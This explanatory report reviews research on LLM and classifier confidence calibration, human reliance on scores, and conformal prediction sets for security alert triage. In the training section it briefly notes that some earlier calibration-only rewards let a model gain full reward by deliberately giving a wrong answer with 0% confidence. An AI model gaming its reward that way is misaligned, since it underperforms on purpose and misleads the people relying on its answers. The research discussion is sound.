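The total is exactly right, so the reliability diagram would show no error. But if the hospital installed its server on Tuesday, the chance of theft is 40%, not 80%. At a 75% threshold, the analyst would isolate the server when she should leave it connected.

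The team can check calibration within any group it thinks of, such as new servers, night shifts or contractors' accounts. But each further split leaves fewer confirmed cases per group, and the score may be poorly calibrated for a group that nobody thought to check.

### How well calibrated are LLMs?

A test of an LLM's calibration has to specify which score it covers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Most recent tests use stated confidence because customers can always ask the model for it.

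LLMs tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely between tasks. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

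Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and present age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Changing the range varied the difficulty without changing the task. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the hardest version, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident. People show the same pattern, probably because confidence changes too little with difficulty.

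This error is bad for security work because analysts are most likely to ask for help with hard alerts. A correction fitted to a mix of easy and hard cases would also lower the easy cases' scores, which were already too low.

Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including physical puzzles, precise arithmetic and facts that no model could know. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing.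 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Claude Opus 4.6, which they call the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question. Their results are better evidence that models differ greatly than that any of them is well calibrated. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, and a security team should test the exact model it uses, because a cheaper one from the same vendor may behave very differently.

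Stated confidence can be useless on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading LLMs to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the score mainly reflected which model gave it. This is only one narrow task, but on it, recalibration could make the five models' scores useful only where confidence was higher for wrong answers, by reversing those scores.

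There is less evidence from security. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave three LLMs 350 real reports about hacking groups and asked for details such as the group's name and the vulnerabilities it had used. They calculated confidence from token probabilities and found the models overconfident, as well as inconsistent when asked the same thing twice. Giving the models examples or extra training helped only partly. Earlier studies had reported better accuracy, but mostly on single sentences or paragraphs, while these reports averaged about 3,000 words. Current models handle long documents much better, so the figures are probably out of date, but the consequences that Mezzi and colleagues describe still apply. If software automatically accepts answers with high confidence and discards the rest, overconfidence can lead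 to the wrong group being blamed for an attack, and underconfidence can leave a real vulnerability off the list of things to fix.

### Training a model to state the right confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from training. Developers commonly reward a reasoning model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and stating 100% confidence every time doesn't reduce the reward.

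Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Usual reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 100% | 0 | −1 |

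Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, it receives 1 when right and loses 1 when wrong, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.60. If it states 80%, the average rises to its maximum of 0.64. A model with a chance p of being right receives p² on average by stating p, so its reward is also higher when it chooses the answer most likely to be right. Under some earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, a model could instead receive the full reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

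Damani and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. ECE was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1% with the new reward, compared with 63.0%). Discrimination rose from 50%, no better than chance, to 69%. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

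They also tried to get better scores from the conventionally trained model without retraining it. Its token probabilities discriminated fairly well, at 72%, but had an ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state had an ECE of only 0.10, but its discrimination was 55%. A team that compared the two methods on ECE alone would have picked the classifier, which was nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

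On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the new training cut ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still enough to put many alerts on the wrong side of a threshold. Hospital alerts would also be unfamiliar to a model trained on general-knowledge questions. A vendor could train the model on security alerts instead, but would need thousands of them with confirmed outcomes. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, so the training method may improve.

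## Do people decide better when they see a confidence score?

Designers hope that people who see confidence scores will accept recommendations with high scores and check those with low scores. An analyst would then spend her time on the alerts where the system is most likely to be wrong. This works only if the score is calibrated and she interprets it correctly. She also needs information the system doesn't have, or her check won't catch its errors.

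Suppose the hospital's system is 96% confident in 50 of its recommendations and 54% confident in another 50, and both scores are calibrated. The analyst follows the system on the first 50 and decides the rest herself.

| Who decides the low-score cases | Correct, high scores (of 50) | Correct, low scores (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 48 | 27 | 75 |
| The analyst, from the same logs (right 50% of the time) | 48 | 25 | 73 |
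| The analyst, after a phone call (right 90% of the time) | 48 | 45 | 93 |

In the second row, she uses the score as its designers intended, and the hospital does slightly worse than if she had accepted every recommendation. The phone call improves the result because it gives her information that isn't in the logs.

### Trust changed but accuracy didn't

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, got a result similar to the one in the second row. They gave 72 people eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked them to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a guess, saw some information from an AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers checked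 that these figures were well calibrated.

People who saw no score switched to the AI's answer about equally often regardless of its confidence. Those who saw one switched much more often when the score was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. They did the same when switching meant handing the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They evidently understood the score and acted on it, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

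The AI was right 75% of the time, and people on their own were right 65% of the time. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, so relying on their own judgment when it was unsure was unlikely to help. People seldom disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so trusting it more in those cases changed few answers.

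Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from their AI. This did not significantly change how much they trusted it. But that AI was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases, compared with 84% for the full version, so knowing marital status can't have helped much. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. An analyst who can phone the administrator is much better placed than these participants, but a border officer who compares the same two photographs as the software may not be.

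### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the confidence score is wrong. They asked 126 people whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence differed between them.

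| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in the confidence score, in either direction, lowered people's accuracy by about five points. Scores that were too high led them to accept more wrong advice, and scores that were too low led them to reject more correct advice.

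People averaged 65% on these photographs without help. If the calibrated group started near that level, it finished at about 77%, better than the AI alone. People and the AI must have made different mistakes, unlike in the income experiment. But everyone saw a score, so the experiment can't separate the score's effect from the effect of the advice. The researchers also counted a score as calibrated if its average matched the AI's accuracy, which is a weaker test than checking accuracy at each level of confidence.

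After ten practice photographs, only 26% of the people shown overconfident scores and 29% of those shown underconfident scores recognised that the scores were too high or too low. Most of the others thought the scores were about right. Participants had not found out which of their practice answers were correct. SOC analysts are often in the same position, because many alerts never get a confirmed outcome.

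In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, overreliance fell from 41% to 32%, but underreliance rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 points without the warning. People also came to doubt the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

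The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI that reported 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Anyone who took the example literally would have discounted the score too much. Even with an accurate warning, the analyst has to correct the score in her head for every alert, so a vendor that knows its scores are ten points too high should correct them before she sees them.

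### The analyst's own confidence

If an analyst weighs the system's confidence against her own, hers needs to be independent of the system's. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, found that it may not be. In the study, 270 people answered three rounds of 40 income questions, working alone in the first round, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

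People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's in the second round and remained closer in the third, when they no longer had the AI. They stated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer to it, so they weren't just copying a number from the screen. Their accuracy without help stayed at about 64% throughout. The shift was moderate, and practice might explain part of it, because no group did all three rounds without an AI.

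Suppose an analyst is right 64% of the time and 65% confident on average. If her confidence drifts up to 80%, she becomes overconfident by 16 points without becoming more accurate. An analyst who started at 95% would benefit from being pulled towards 80%. In either case, comparing the analyst's confidence with the system's becomes less informative. One version of the experiment gave each decision to whichever of the two was more confident, and that rule can't work well if both tend towards 80%.

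People's confidence drifted toward the AI's by about the same amount whether the AI advised them, worked with them as an equal or made the decisions while they watched. Operators who only monitor a system may therefore be affected too. Telling people immediately whether each answer was right weakened the drift, and with this feedback their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the third round than in the first.

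This influence might also be useful in training. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether novices can learn to judge probabilities from an AI. Participants practised with feedback, then with an AI's predictions shown after each judgement, and then took a test with neither. The AI was about 94% accurate, and the researchers displayed its probabilities in one of three ways. They conclude that people can learn this way, but that the display best calibrated to the AI is not necessarily the best for teaching. One possible reason is that very high confidence is justified for a very accurate AI but not for a novice who copies it. A hospital might therefore want one display for training new analysts and another for the night shift.

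### A calibrated score can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated confidence score can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions, because of how the score combines with what they already believe.

Suppose the hospital's analyst forms a first impression of 200 alerts before she sees the system's estimate of the chance of theft.

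| System's score | Her first impression | Alerts | Real thefts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Harmless | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | Theft | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | Harmless | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 80% | Theft | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 alerts scored at 60% are real, as are 80 of the 100 scored at 80%. Her impressions are informative too. About 82% of the alerts that look like theft to her are real, compared with 49% of those that look harmless.

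The third row could arise because the system gives 80% mainly when it sees an unfamiliar address. If she still thinks the login is harmless, it is usually because she knows the administrator is at his sister's flat, which removes the main reason for the score. When the score is 60%, her impression is only a vague feeling and adds no information.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should isolate the server whenever the chance of theft is above 50%, which is every row except the third. She would then make 152 correct decisions out of 200. But when an alert looked harmless, she would have to isolate the server at a score of 60% and leave it connected at 80%. If she treats a higher score as a stronger reason to act, she won't do this, and the best she can do is ignore the score and follow her first impression, which gives 142 correct decisions.

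Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that there are infinitely many cases like this, but not how common they are in practice. They propose making the score "human-aligned", which means that if one case has a higher score than another, and the person's own confidence is the same or higher, the event should be at least as likely to be real. One way to do this is to calibrate the score separately for each level of her confidence. The software would ask for her impression first, then show 20% in the third row and 95% in the fourth. She could then follow the 50% threshold and make all 152 correct decisions.

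This takes more data than ordinary calibration because the hospital needs enough confirmed outcomes at every combination of score and impression. It would also have to repeat the work if a new analyst's impressions meant something different. A faithful explanation that the address produced most of the score might be an easier alternative, but she would have to notice the connection at ten to three in the morning.

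The test of the theory used 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans, who had judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes with an AI's help. As the theory assumes, people's confidence that something was true rose steadily with the AI's. People did better with the AI than alone on all four tasks. On paintings, for example, their AUROC rose from 73% to 82%, but the AI alone reached 87%. People with the AI's help did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where its confidence scores were also best aligned with their own.

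This fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about the conclusion because they did not vary the alignment within a single task. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) concludes, as its title indicates, that alignment does matter.

Li and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones. This result could encourage vendors to exaggerate scores to get the right reaction from users, which Li and colleagues warn could become manipulation when the stakes are high or the vendor has an interest in the choice. Exaggerated scores would also mislead anyone who compares them with a threshold.

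### Alarms that say how sure they are

Security staff often get an alarm with no confidence score. A *likelihood alarm* shows a degree of certainty, such as "possible attack" or "likely attack". Sorkin and colleagues wrote about these alarms in 1988, as did Wiczorek and Manzey in 2014.

A confidence score can help an analyst choose which alarms to investigate. Suppose a SOC gets 100 alarms in a night, 10 of which are real, and the analyst has time to investigate 20. If the alarms all look the same and she picks at random, she will find 2 real attacks on average. Now suppose the system labels 20 alarms "likely", of which 8 are real, and the other 80 "possible", of which 2 are real. She will find 8 real attacks if she investigates the 20 labelled "likely".

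This benefit depends on discrimination, not calibration. The analyst would find the same 8 attacks if the labels were "red" and "amber" with no percentages attached. But the labels also give her a reason to close every "possible" alarm unread, and 2 real attacks are among them. An attacker who learns to stay in that category could go unnoticed for a long time. The SOC could reduce this risk by having her investigate a few "possible" alarms at random each night.

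Baggage screeners, by contrast, can't leave 80 alarms for later. Huegli and colleagues (2020) studied airport screeners who worked with automated explosives detection. How often screeners act on the box the scanner draws doesn't show whether a percentage beside it would help them.

Showing a percentage might even do harm. Explosives are so rare in luggage that a calibrated score for a typical alarm could be 0.01%, and a screener who saw that figure all day might stop looking. Yet if missing a bomb is more than about 10,000 times as bad as opening a bag needlessly, the screener should open the bag even at 0.01%. It would probably be safer to tell screeners what to do at each alarm level and leave the probabilities to the people who set the levels.

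### Words, numbers and ranges

The official American range for "likely" is 55% to 80%, which includes the hospital's 75% threshold for isolating the server. An analyst who reads "theft is likely" therefore can't tell whether the chance is above or below the threshold, even if she knows the official definition. She could tell from a number, provided it was calibrated.

Words have advantages too, because they are quick to read and don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Dreslin and Baweja's review for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes an experiment by Dhami and colleagues that compared words with visual displays in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to probabilities expressed in words, but they were inconsistent whichever format they used, so switching to a chart is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

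A range such as "60% to 90%" can show that an estimate is poorly supported, and it suggests that more information could change the answer. It doesn't settle an immediate decision any better than a word does, because this range also includes the 75% threshold. The system should show what the range represents, since it could be the spread between three detectors that gave 60%, 75% and 90%, or a statistical margin of error from a hundred past cases.

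LLMs add another difficulty because their users usually read a paragraph as well as a score. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that readers overestimate how accurate LLMs are, and that longer explanations increase their trust. Length is poor evidence of accuracy, since an LLM can write a long, fluent explanation of a guess. If a hospital displays "54%" above a long, persuasive incident summary, its analysts may remember the summary better than the score. The hospital could limit every summary to the same few lines, whatever the score, so that at least the length doesn't mislead them.

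The wording of a confidence statement can also matter. Dreslin and Baweja cite research by Juanchich and colleagues in which people interpreted "I am certain" differently from impersonal statements such as "It is uncertain", depending on the speaker's expertise.

Several newer experiments in the review had more encouraging results for showing uncertainty. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that novices slowed down, thought more analytically and were less likely to over-rely on a model when they saw how uncertain its predictions were. In a master's thesis by Siegling, people lost less trust after an AI's mistake if it had disclosed its uncertainty. Reyes and colleagues found that a visual display of uncertainty increased trust for 58% of participants who began with a negative attitude to AI.

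The last two results are about trust, and higher trust is an improvement only if people had been trusting the AI too little. Salimzadeh and colleagues also found that people relied on AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. Analysts may therefore find a score hardest to use well on the alerts where they most want help.

These experiments don't establish how professional intelligence analysts use scores from an LLM. Dreslin and Baweja call this unclear and propose interviewing analysts at four American national laboratories, but the interviews had not begun as of July 2025. They also suggest a later experiment comparing how different ways of expressing uncertainty affect trust, reliance and accuracy. That experiment would be more informative than interviews about the same displays.

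### Ministers and senior officials

The person who acts on an intelligence assessment may never see the AI system's confidence score, because an analyst reads it first and turns it into a judgement. British intelligence bodies commissioned the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, to find out how analysts should make that judgement. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented findings from an AI classifier about a threat to an election.

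The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than identify its cause. All were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other sources. They would use the AI's findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

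Some participants wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the model. Others couldn't follow those details, and the technically minded officials led the discussion. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." A more detailed score would probably not have helped that person.

The officials expressed these attitudes in an exercise, knowing that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Asking for corroboration is sensible if the second source is independent, but applying extra scrutiny only to AI could lead officials to rely on it too little. An official who asks for a second source when software reports a threat, but accepts the same claim from a trusted colleague, may be applying less scrutiny to the weaker evidence.

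The study recommends simplifying the technical information in stages. An analyst would reduce the model's error rates and the origin of its training data to two measures, how accurate it is and how consistent it has been. She would combine these into a "statistical confidence" rating, which would help her choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, the standard British vocabulary for likelihood, and write a separate statement of analytic confidence. Officials would read the final judgement in plain language and could ask for a technical annex.

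The plain summary with an optional annex suits the differences among the officials, but the single rating is harder to defend. A model that is accurate but erratic and one that is consistent but often wrong might both be rated "moderate", although an official should respond to them differently. She could ask for another run of the first model, while the second would probably repeat its mistake. Accuracy and consistency also don't measure the strength of the evidence for this particular finding. Two short sentences would help her more than one rating: "The model has been right in about 80% of similar cases. This finding depends on a single source that nobody has confirmed."

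## How are lists of alternatives made, and do they help in controlled experiments?

A score of 54% for theft leaves a 46% chance of something else, and the analyst cannot tell from the score what that might be. A list of alternatives can show other possibilities. It may contain explanations of what happened, such as theft or planned maintenance, or possible actions, such as isolating the server or disabling the account.

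Suppose the hospital's system escalates an alert to a senior analyst with four possible causes: theft (54%), maintenance (26%), an authorised test by a security firm hired to imitate attackers (16%), and misconfigured software (4%). Suppose also that these percentages are calibrated and that she can roughly estimate how much harm each action would do.

| Action | Harm if it is theft | Harm if it is anything else | Expected harm |
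|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Disable the account | 1 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Leave it running | 9 | 0 | 4.86 |

Disabling the account is the best choice, but she may never consider it if the system offers only isolation, and a longer list of causes would not help. The list of causes helps her decide what to investigate first. Any given action would do the same harm whether the cause is maintenance, a test or a misconfiguration, so she only has to find out now whether it is theft, and can leave telling the other three apart until the morning.

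The experiments below all test lists of possible answers, because researchers can check which answer was right. They provide almost no evidence about lists of actions.

### Top few, prediction set or LLM

The simplest list contains a fixed number of the classifier's top outputs, such as the three causes with the highest scores. If an alert has a 97% score for theft, the list still includes two other causes that hardly deserve attention. It also includes only three causes when the scores are spread evenly over ten, although the true cause is then probably one of the other seven. A security team can count afterwards how often the top three included the true cause, but it can't choose that frequency in advance.

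A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The list gets longer when the classifier is less certain.

An LLM can write its own hypotheses, including causes that nobody put on the classifier's list. A classifier with four labels can't suggest that a nurse borrowed the administrator's account, but an LLM might. The danger is that its hypotheses may differ only in wording. Suppose the analyst asks for five possible causes and gets these:

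- a stolen password
- a successful phishing email
- a compromised administrator account
- malware that copied a saved login
- an attacker who bought the password online

In all five alternatives, an outsider is using the account, so one phone call to the administrator could count against all of them. The list leaves out maintenance, a test and the sister's flat. She may overestimate how many different possibilities she has weighed.

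Software could group the hypotheses by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues did with sampled answers, and show one from each group. The analyst can also check for duplicates by asking what observation would distinguish two entries and whether seeing it would change what she does. If she can't think of such an observation, she can treat the two entries as the same hypothesis.

Asking the LLM the same question repeatedly may not produce much variety either. If it names maintenance in 5% of its answers, maintenance has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten tries (0.95¹⁰). The hospital can test any of these methods on past alerts by counting how often the list included the confirmed cause. The five hypotheses above would succeed whenever an outsider had stolen the account and fail otherwise.

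### Building a prediction set for the hospital

The usual way to build a prediction set is *conformal prediction*, which works with any classifier that scores its answers. The hospital wants lists that include the true cause 90% of the time:

1. The security team collects 99 past escalated alerts with confirmed causes, none of which the classifier saw in training.
2. For each alert, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true cause. If the cause was maintenance and the classifier gave maintenance 70%, the error score is 0.30.
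3. It sorts the 99 error scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new alert, the software keeps every cause with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

| Possible cause | Probability | Error score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 54% | 0.46 | Yes |
| Maintenance | 26% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Authorised test | 16% | 0.84 | Yes |
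| Misconfiguration | 4% | 0.96 | No |

The general rule for the position in step 3 is:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of past alerts and α is the share of misses the hospital will tolerate. With 99 alerts and α at 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

If the new alert is like the old ones, the error score of its true cause is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the set has a 90% chance of including the true cause.

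This argument holds even if the classifier's percentages are not calibrated or the classifier is poor. A poor classifier would have given many true causes low probabilities, so the 90th error score might be 0.97 instead of 0.85. The software would then keep every cause with a probability of at least 3%, which here means all four. The list would still contain the true cause 90% of the time, but it would not narrow down the possible causes.

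The hospital also needs enough past alerts with confirmed causes to reach the coverage it wants. For 99% coverage, 99 alerts are just enough, and the threshold is the largest error score among them. With 50 alerts, the formula sets the threshold at the 51st score, which does not exist, so the software would have to list every possible cause.

### What the 90% covers

The guarantee holds on average across many alerts and many possible collections of 99 past cases. A hospital has only one such collection, so its long-run coverage will typically be a few percentage points above or below 90%.

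A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all alerts, so the chance that the list includes the cause of a particular alert may be higher or lower. Suppose 90 of every 100 alerts are routine and 10 are unusual, and the list includes the true cause for 98% of the routine alerts but only 18% of the unusual ones. Average coverage is exactly 90%, yet the list for an unusual alert will usually omit the true cause. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that coverage may fall short in particular groups, including the cases that get the longest lists.

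New alerts must also resemble the past ones. This condition, called *exchangeability*, means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change the probability of the whole collection. A new remote-working policy could break it, as could confirming the causes of only the easiest alerts.

An attacker can deliberately keep the correct explanation off the list. Suppose a thief learns when the hospital does its maintenance and logs in then. The classifier gives maintenance 80% and theft 9%, and theft drops off the list. If 5% of escalated alerts are thefts, the lists could miss every theft and still have 90% coverage overall, provided they included the correct explanation for about 95% of the other alerts. A security team should therefore check coverage separately for thefts. It could also set the software to always list theft, since adding an entry can't reduce coverage.

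Even when the guarantee holds, it is not obvious how the analyst should use a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set may be better than a single answer at showing that several labels fit the available information, but argues that the best way to use one is underdefined. If the hospital's screen lists theft, maintenance and a test without their scores, the analyst can't tell whether theft is at 54% or 34%. At 34%, leaving the server running would have an expected harm of 3.06, barely worse than isolating it, while at 54% it would be much worse. With calibrated probabilities, she could calculate the expected harm of each action.

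### Do prediction sets improve accuracy?

Cresswell's team ran a preregistered trial with 450 people from the general population. Participants identified household objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told people how often that was.

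The table gives differences in accuracy as effect sizes, where 1.0 means the two groups' averages were one standard deviation apart. All the differences were statistically significant except the one of 0.3.

| Task | Average length of set | Top three vs no help | Set vs no help | Set vs top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

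These are sizeable benefits. In the emotions task, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three. When the researchers repeated the task with slightly longer sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Prediction sets made people significantly faster only at classifying names.

The improvement was greatest when the set contained a single answer. Such a set is a recommendation, so part of the benefit came from leaving alternatives out when the model's confidence was high. This makes the trial weaker evidence that people benefit from weighing several answers. The trial also had no group that saw one answer with a confidence score, which might have worked just as well. In the previous experiment on this question, by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the top two answers did no better than showing a confidence score.

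On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people who had its help. In the emotions task, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with prediction sets. In the photograph task, people with any kind of help beat the model on average. But when the model was especially bad at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a battery, its prediction sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

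*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared four conditions in an experiment with 600 people: no help, one answer with its score, ten answers with their scores, and a prediction set without scores. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the images had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, unlike anything in the data used to build the sets.

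Over the whole experiment, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. The averages for the three kinds of help are similar, but they combine images with very different results.

| Images | Average length of set | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy for the model | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
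| Undistorted, hard | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy images, the sets gave people extra labels to read when the model's first answer was already right. On hard images, the first answer was often wrong and the sets did better, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped for undistorted images. Set length also mattered, as accuracy with a prediction set was only 53% on other hard, undistorted images whose sets averaged about 51 labels.

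People without help scored 52% on the images in the last row, so reading 91 labels was no better than working without the model. On the images in the row above, people without help scored 24%, which was better than people who saw one answer. A single wrong answer evidently misled people more than a long list did.

When people answered wrongly, the right answer was often on the list they had been shown. On undistorted images, it was there for 60% of the wrong answers given with prediction sets and 80% of those given with lists of ten. An analyst can likewise miss the true cause of an alert even when the set includes it.

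The two trials conflict less than they appear to, because their sets differed in size. Cresswell's sets averaged about two labels, drawn from 10 or 20 possibilities, while Zhang's sets for hard images were several times longer, drawn from 1,000. The hospital's set of three is closer to Cresswell's, but a system that has to name one of several hundred hacking groups could easily produce sets more like Zhang's.

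The distorted images tested the sets under unfamiliar conditions but not against an adversary. The formal guarantee no longer applied to these images, but coverage stayed high because the sets grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing deliberate attacks on the model's scores, which could make the model assign high confidence to a wrong answer and keep the set short.

### Should the analyst have to choose from the list?

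A system can present the list as advice or require people to choose from it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared the two approaches in a study where 2,751 people made 194,407 judgements about blurry photographs in 16 categories. The strict version required people to pick a label from the list, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and name a different label.

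People were more accurate in the strict version across all settings that gave competitive results. Being able to choose "Other" sometimes let them find the right answer when the set had left it out, but they more often gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set.

This result depends on how much people know that the model doesn't. In the experiment, people saw only the same photograph as the classifier, and on their own they were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the classifier. But the hospital's analyst may know that a supplier updated the server's software this evening, which makes misconfiguration by far the most likely cause. The classifier gave misconfiguration 4% and the software dropped it from the list, so a strict rule would stop her from choosing it. A strict rule would also help the thief who has pushed theft off the list, because no analyst could put it back.

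Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm*: a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. An improvement in average accuracy can hide it. Suppose an analyst handles 100 alerts:

| True cause | Alerts | Right on her own | Right when restricted to the set |
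|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Not in the set | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **76** | **80** |

The hospital sees a net gain of four correct decisions, but not that the restriction turned six right answers into wrong ones. If those six cases were thefts and the ten newly correct decisions were about telling maintenance from tests, the hospital would be worse off.

Straitouri and colleagues propose setting a limit on this harm before using the system. The team needs past cases in which people answered without help, and counts those in which the person was right but the set would have left out the right answer. It then lengthens the sets until the count satisfies this condition:

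(harmful cases + 1) / (past cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 past cases, the team can accept four harmful cases if the limit is 5%, and none if it is 1%. A hospital would already have the records it needs if its analysts commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice.

In tests on the blurry photographs, every setting that removed any labels did some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit on harm, so a team has to choose how much accuracy to give up. The calculation assumes that shortening a list never causes a person to choose wrongly if the right answer stays on it. This is plausible, but nobody can check it for an individual, because a person can see a case for the first time only once. A weaker assumption about averages can be tested, but it often leaves a wide range of possible harm.

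The method also treats every mistake as equally harmful, which doesn't suit security decisions. For the hospital, a lenient list that always includes theft seems safer than a strict one, even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat.

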